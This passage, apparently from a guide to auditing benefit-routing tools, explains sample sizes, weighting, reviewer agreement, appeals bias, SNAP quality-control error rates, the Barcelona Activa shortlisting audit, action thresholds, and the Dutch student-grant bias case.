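Measuring a rate of about 2% to within one percentage point takes about 750 cases. Measuring it to within half a point takes about 3,000, because halving the margin quadruples the sample needed. The size of the caseload hardly matters, so a state with 800,000 fast-track cases needs about the same sample as one with 80,000.

These formulas fail when a sample contains no errors, because they give a margin of zero. If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so the sample can't rule out rates up to about that level. If a manager finds no errors in 300 checks, the true rate could still be 1%, which would mean 800 errors among the 80,000 fast-track cases.

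All of this assumes that staff finish every review. Suppose they can't reach 50 of the 1,000 fast-track households. If none of those 50 cases contains an error, the error rate is 2%, and if all 50 do, it is 7%. Replacing the missing households with ones that are easier to reach would hide the problem, because people who don't answer the phone may have different circumstances. The agency should report the unfinished cases and keep trying to reach those households.

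### Measuring small groups

If 2,000 of the 80,000 fast-track households sent their documents in Spanish, a random sample of 1,000 would include only about 25 of them. Even at an error rate of 8%, those 25 would have about two errors, too few to tell whether the cause was poor translation or chance.

The agency can instead sample 400 of these households and 600 of the others. Suppose it finds 32 errors in the Spanish files (8%) and 11 in the rest (1.8%).

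| | Documents in Spanish | All others |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-track cases | 2,000 | 78,000 |
| Sampled | 400 | 600 |
| Cases each sampled file stands for | 5 | 130 |
| Errors found | 32 | 11 |
| Errors implied | 160 | 1,430 |

The unweighted rate is 43 in 1,000, or 4.3%, but the weighted total is 1,590 errors, or about 2%. From the oversample, the agency can estimate that the Spanish files have an error rate of roughly 5% to 11%. The margin of error on the overall fast-track rate rises only from 0.9 to about 1.0 percentage points. The agency has to choose these groups before it draws the sample. If it searches 40 groups afterwards for the worst result, chance alone will probably make at least one look bad.

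### Checking the reviewers

The same sample can measure what caseworkers do with a label. Suppose the original caseworkers had corrected 45 of the 60 errors in the sample of full-review cases. That implies that full review corrects 1,800 errors and leaves 600. After review, 2,200 errors remain in the whole caseload, nearly three-quarters of them on the fast track.

Caseworkers can also introduce errors. If they had wrongly refused 11 of the 440 sampled households with nothing wrong, that would suggest about 440 wrongful refusals among the 17,600 such households in the full caseload. An agency that counts only corrections would miss these households.

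#### Double review

The second reviewer can be wrong too. The agency can find out how often by having two people decide the same files separately. Suppose one marks 40 of 500 files as errors, the other marks 35, and 28 files are on both lists. They agree on 481 files, or 96%, but much of that agreement could be chance, since two people marking files at random at those rates would agree on about 86%. Of the 47 files that at least one of them marked as errors, both marked only 28, or about 60%.

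The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many errors both reviewers missed. The second reviewer found 28 of the first reviewer's 40 errors, or 70%. If the second reviewer's 35 errors are also 70% of all errors, the total is 50. The two reviewers found 47 between them, so both missed about three. The true number is probably higher, since an error that is hard for one person to spot is usually hard for the other. If both learned the same wrong rule, they will agree perfectly and miss every error it causes. A third person should settle the disagreements, and someone who knows the law should check a few of the cases where the reviewers agreed.

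#### Random assignment

Comparing reviewers is fair only if they get similar cases. If the office gives the hardest files to its best reviewer, that reviewer may have the worst figures. Assigning files at random solves this. Suppose one reviewer confirms a problem in 20% of 200 random referrals and another in 35% of 200. The gap is 15 points, with a margin of error of about nine points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance and suggests that a claimant's result depends partly on who reviews the file. The gap doesn't show which reviewer is right, so the office still needs to have a sample of both reviewers' files decided again.

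A comparison group matters for the same reason when an office changes its screens or training, as the Colorado unemployment trial showed.

#### Appeals

Appeal results come free, but the people who appeal choose themselves. Suppose an agency refuses 1,000 English speakers and 1,000 people with limited English.

| | English speakers | Limited English |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals | 100 | 200 |
| Appeals | 50 | 15 |
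| Refusals reversed | 30 | 10 |
| Reversal rate | 60% | 67% |

The reversal rates look similar in the two groups and are far higher than the share of refusals that were wrong, which is 10% in one group and 20% in the other. The number of reversals is even more misleading, because it is three times as high in the group with half as many wrong refusals. Appeals are still useful as a warning. Five hearings about the same error in reading payslips are a good reason to test that rule on everyone, but they can't be used to estimate an error rate.

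### What SNAP's random audit already measures

SNAP agencies have reviewed random samples of cases for decades. Together, states check about 50,000 cases a year, according to USDA's *SNAP Quality Control*. Under *§ 275.11 Sampling* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, a state with at least 60,000 participating households must select at least 2,400 of them a year. It may select 1,020 if it promises not to challenge its error rate because of the smaller sample. Every household in the group under review must have an equal or known chance of selection, and staff can't replace a selected household with another.

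Households that receive benefits get a thorough review. eCFR's *§ 275.12 Review of active cases* requires staff to examine the file, interview the household (normally in person) and contact sources such as banks when the household lacks adequate documents. Staff then compare the correct benefit with the amount the state authorised, and these comparisons produce the payment error rate.

#### The separate check on denials

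States also draw a sample of denials, suspensions and terminations. A state with 5,000 or more of these a month must select at least 800 a year, or 680 under the same promise. eCFR's *§ 275.13 Review of negative cases* describes a lighter check, in which staff look mainly at whether the file supports the reason in the notice and may contact the household if it doesn't. If an employer reported the wrong wages and nobody questioned them, a wrong denial could look correct in the file.

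The result is the case and procedural error rate (CAPER), which was 44.5% in fiscal 2023. USDA's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates* reports that the decision itself was inaccurate in 17% of cases, and that many of the other errors were unclear or late notices and mistakes in procedure. *Case and Procedural Error Rates (CAPER) Fiscal Year 2024* gives a national rate of 43.81%.

The CAPER includes procedural errors, and its denominator is adverse decisions, not eligible people. The anti-hunger group FRAC (2026) therefore overstates the problem when it treats a CAPER above 50% as meaning that a state wrongfully cut off or denied more than half of eligible applicants and participants. But FRAC also identifies a way the rate can understate the problem. If an applicant can't get through to a caseworker for the required interview, the state can record a proper denial for a missed interview.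 A 17% rate of inaccurate decisions is already bad, and it may leave out some of the families with the best reason to complain.

#### Double review on a national scale

Federal staff check the states' work by re-reviewing part of each sample. For a large state, eCFR's *§ 275.3 Federal monitoring* sets a target of 400 active cases and 160 denials, suspensions or terminations. When state and federal reviewers disagree about a case, the state can take the dispute to an arbitrator who isn't directly involved in the checks.

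USDA then uses the cases that both sides reviewed to adjust the state's figures, by a method set out in the eCFR. For example, suppose state reviewers find an average underpayment of $4.00 per case in the full sample and $3.60 in the part that federal staff also reviewed. Federal staff find $4.40 in those same cases. If each extra dollar in the state's findings goes with $1.10 in the federal ones, the adjusted average is

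$4.40 + 1.10 × ($4.00 − $3.60) = $4.84

An agency could use the same design to test a routing tool. Ordinary reviewers would check a large sample, and the agency's best experts would recheck a smaller one.

The second check is necessary because a state's own reviewers produce the number that can cost the state money. USDA found problems with the quality of states' data for fiscal 2015 and responded with new guidance and training. Likewise, the staff who check a routing tool should not report to the manager who bought it.

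#### What the audit needs before it can test a routing tool

The simplest addition is to record each sampled case's label, score, threshold and software version. Without this record, the state can't tell which errors occurred in fast-tracked cases. The state also needs to sample more flagged cases. If a tool flags 10% of households, a sample of 1,020 will contain only about 102 flagged cases. With an error rate of 12% among those cases, the margin of error would be about six percentage points.

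A harder problem is that quality control examines the benefit after caseworkers have had a chance to correct it. Suppose a tool flags 100 files, 60 contain an error and caseworkers fix them all. The audit will find no errors in the flagged files, and the tool's flags will look useless. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) uses the term "intervention effects" for the general difficulty, which is that analysts can see what happened after the decision that was made but not what would have happened after the alternative. The state can easily avoid this here by saving the draft decision before anyone acts on the flag.

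The samples also leave out households under investigation for deliberately breaking the rules. This is a serious omission for a tool that looks for fraud, because if its flags start investigations, the audit will miss some of the households the tool affects most. The state would need a separate sample of those households.

Finally, the audit would need dates to show delays. APHSA (2026), which represents state human services agencies, says the payment error rate doesn't measure timeliness. A tool could therefore leave thousands of honest families waiting two months without changing the rate.

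### Following people through every stage

An error rate describes one point in a case, but applicants pass through several filters. The best recent audit that follows applicants through these filters is of a public employment agency rather than a benefits office. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) examines how Barcelona Activa, the city's economic development agency, matches job seekers with employers. The data cover about 497,000 pairings of candidates with vacancies from September 2017 to September 2022.

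The process has seven stages:

1. An employer submits a vacancy.
2. The agency assigns it to an analyst.
3. The analyst turns the requirements into filters and keywords.
4. The analyst searches TalentClue, a commercial recruitment platform.
5. The platform returns some of the profiles.
6. The analyst chooses a shortlist.
7. The employer interviews people and decides.

Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Shortlisting rates for women and men were less equal.

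| Vacancies | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Women's rate ÷ men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

Women were at a disadvantage for the better-paid and full-time jobs. A ratio below 0.80 is a common warning sign of hiring discrimination in the United States, though Galdón-Clavell treats it as a benchmark rather than a legal test. In real estate and architecture, women were 27.0% of matched candidates but only 14.6% of those shortlisted. People aged 55 and over were missing from every stage, although they make up 15.6% of the city's labour force. The agency may have failed to reach them, or someone may have removed them from the data.

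The audit can't determine whether the platform, the analysts or the candidates' circumstances caused these gaps. The data didn't include the analysts' keywords, the profiles that the platform left out, or the candidates' qualifications and experience. Nearly a quarter of the entries lacked the candidate's gender. The hiring totals may also be incomplete, since the agency didn't systematically collect results from employers. Because one person can appear in many pairings, tests that treat each pairing as independent will make the results look more certain than they are.

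Even so, a benefits agency should copy the approach. It could follow each application from the online form through document checks, routing, the decision and payment to the next renewal, and record who drops out or waits at each stage. Small gaps can add up. If one group gets through each of four stages at 90% of the rate of everyone else, it reaches the end at 66% of their rate, even though the ratio at every stage is above 0.80. Gaps in opposite directions can also cancel out in the total, as when a group gets more wrong refusals at one stage and more wrong approvals at another.

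In Barcelona, the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, while the overall rate fell from about 18% to 9%. An audit of either year alone would have been misleading about the other. Galdón-Clavell recommends continuous monitoring, with set procedures for when a gap grows too large.

### Deciding in advance when to act

An agency should choose those procedures before it sees any results. Otherwise, a manager who needs the fast track to clear a backlog can find a reason to accept this month's error rate. Even the choice of formula can determine whether the tool passes. In the example with 80,000 fast-track cases, the simple formula gives an upper bound on the error rate of 2.9%, while Wilson's method, which is more reliable for rare errors, gives 3.1%. If the limit is 3%, the tool passes under the simple formula but fails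 under Wilson's method.

An office might adopt limits like these, with numbers that suit its own programme:

| Result | Action |
|---|---|
| The fast-track error rate could plausibly exceed 3% | Change the threshold, if errors cluster just below it |
| A group's false-referral rate is clearly more than 1.5 times everyone else's | Suspend the label and choose cases at random until staff find the cause |
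| An automatic refusal is wrong because of a faulty rule | Suspend automatic refusals under that rule the same day |
| A rule misstates the law | Correct it and reopen every past case it could have affected |

Changing the threshold helps only if higher-scoring cases are generally more likely to contain errors. Suppose 12 of the 20 errors in the fast-track sample come from the 10,000 cases just below the threshold. Sending those cases to full review would expose about 960 errors. If the errors were spread evenly across the fast track, the same 10,000 reviews would expose only about 200. In that case, the agency should look for a better criterion instead.

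The limits also have to allow for chance. An office that tests every week for a change in the error rate, at the usual 95% level, will get two or three false alarms a year when nothing has changed. It can respond to a bad week by drawing a larger sample, and change the thresholds only if that sample confirms the result. It doesn't need a larger sample to act on a wrongful refusal with a known cause.

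SNAP has some limits of this kind. A state with a payment error rate of 6% or more must send USDA a plan for correcting the causes. FRAC reports that the trigger for wrongful and badly handled denials is a rate above the national average. That is a poor limit because it gets easier to stay under as states get worse. In fiscal 2024, North Carolina's rate for these denials was 42.82%, just below the national average.

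Reopening past cases is the most expensive action, and it is easy for agencies to correct only the cases in their sample. Under SNAP's rules, each wrong denial that reviewers find goes back to the state for correction, including any lost benefits. But suppose a state makes 60,000 denials, suspensions and terminations a year and reviews a sample of 800. If 17% of the decisions were wrong, reviewers would find 136 errors in the sample, and about 10,000 other households would not be told that their decisions were wrong.

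The agency can't reopen all 60,000 cases, but it can look for causes the errors share. Suppose 14 of the 20 errors in the fast-track sample came from software that read two-weekly pay as weekly. Each error stands for 80 cases, so the fault probably affected about 1,100 households. The agency can find them by running the corrected software on every past case with two-weekly pay, without waiting for anyone to complain.

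From 2012 to 2023, the Dutch agency that pays student grants used education type, age and distance from the parents' home to decide which students were at high risk of claiming wrongly. Holstege and colleagues report that the agency scored more than 350,000 students, and that its unequal treatment of those with a non-European migration background went unnoticed for more than ten years. In 2024 the government apologised and announced €61 million in compensation.

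Their bias detection tool later identified vocational students who lived near their parents as the group with the most unequal labels. This matched official statistics on migration background. The tool needed only the students' characteristics and labels, so the grants agency could have run a similar check years earlier without knowing anyone's ethnicity or which students had claimed wrongly. An agency that deletes old labels when it replaces its software will have trouble finding the people whose cases it should review again.
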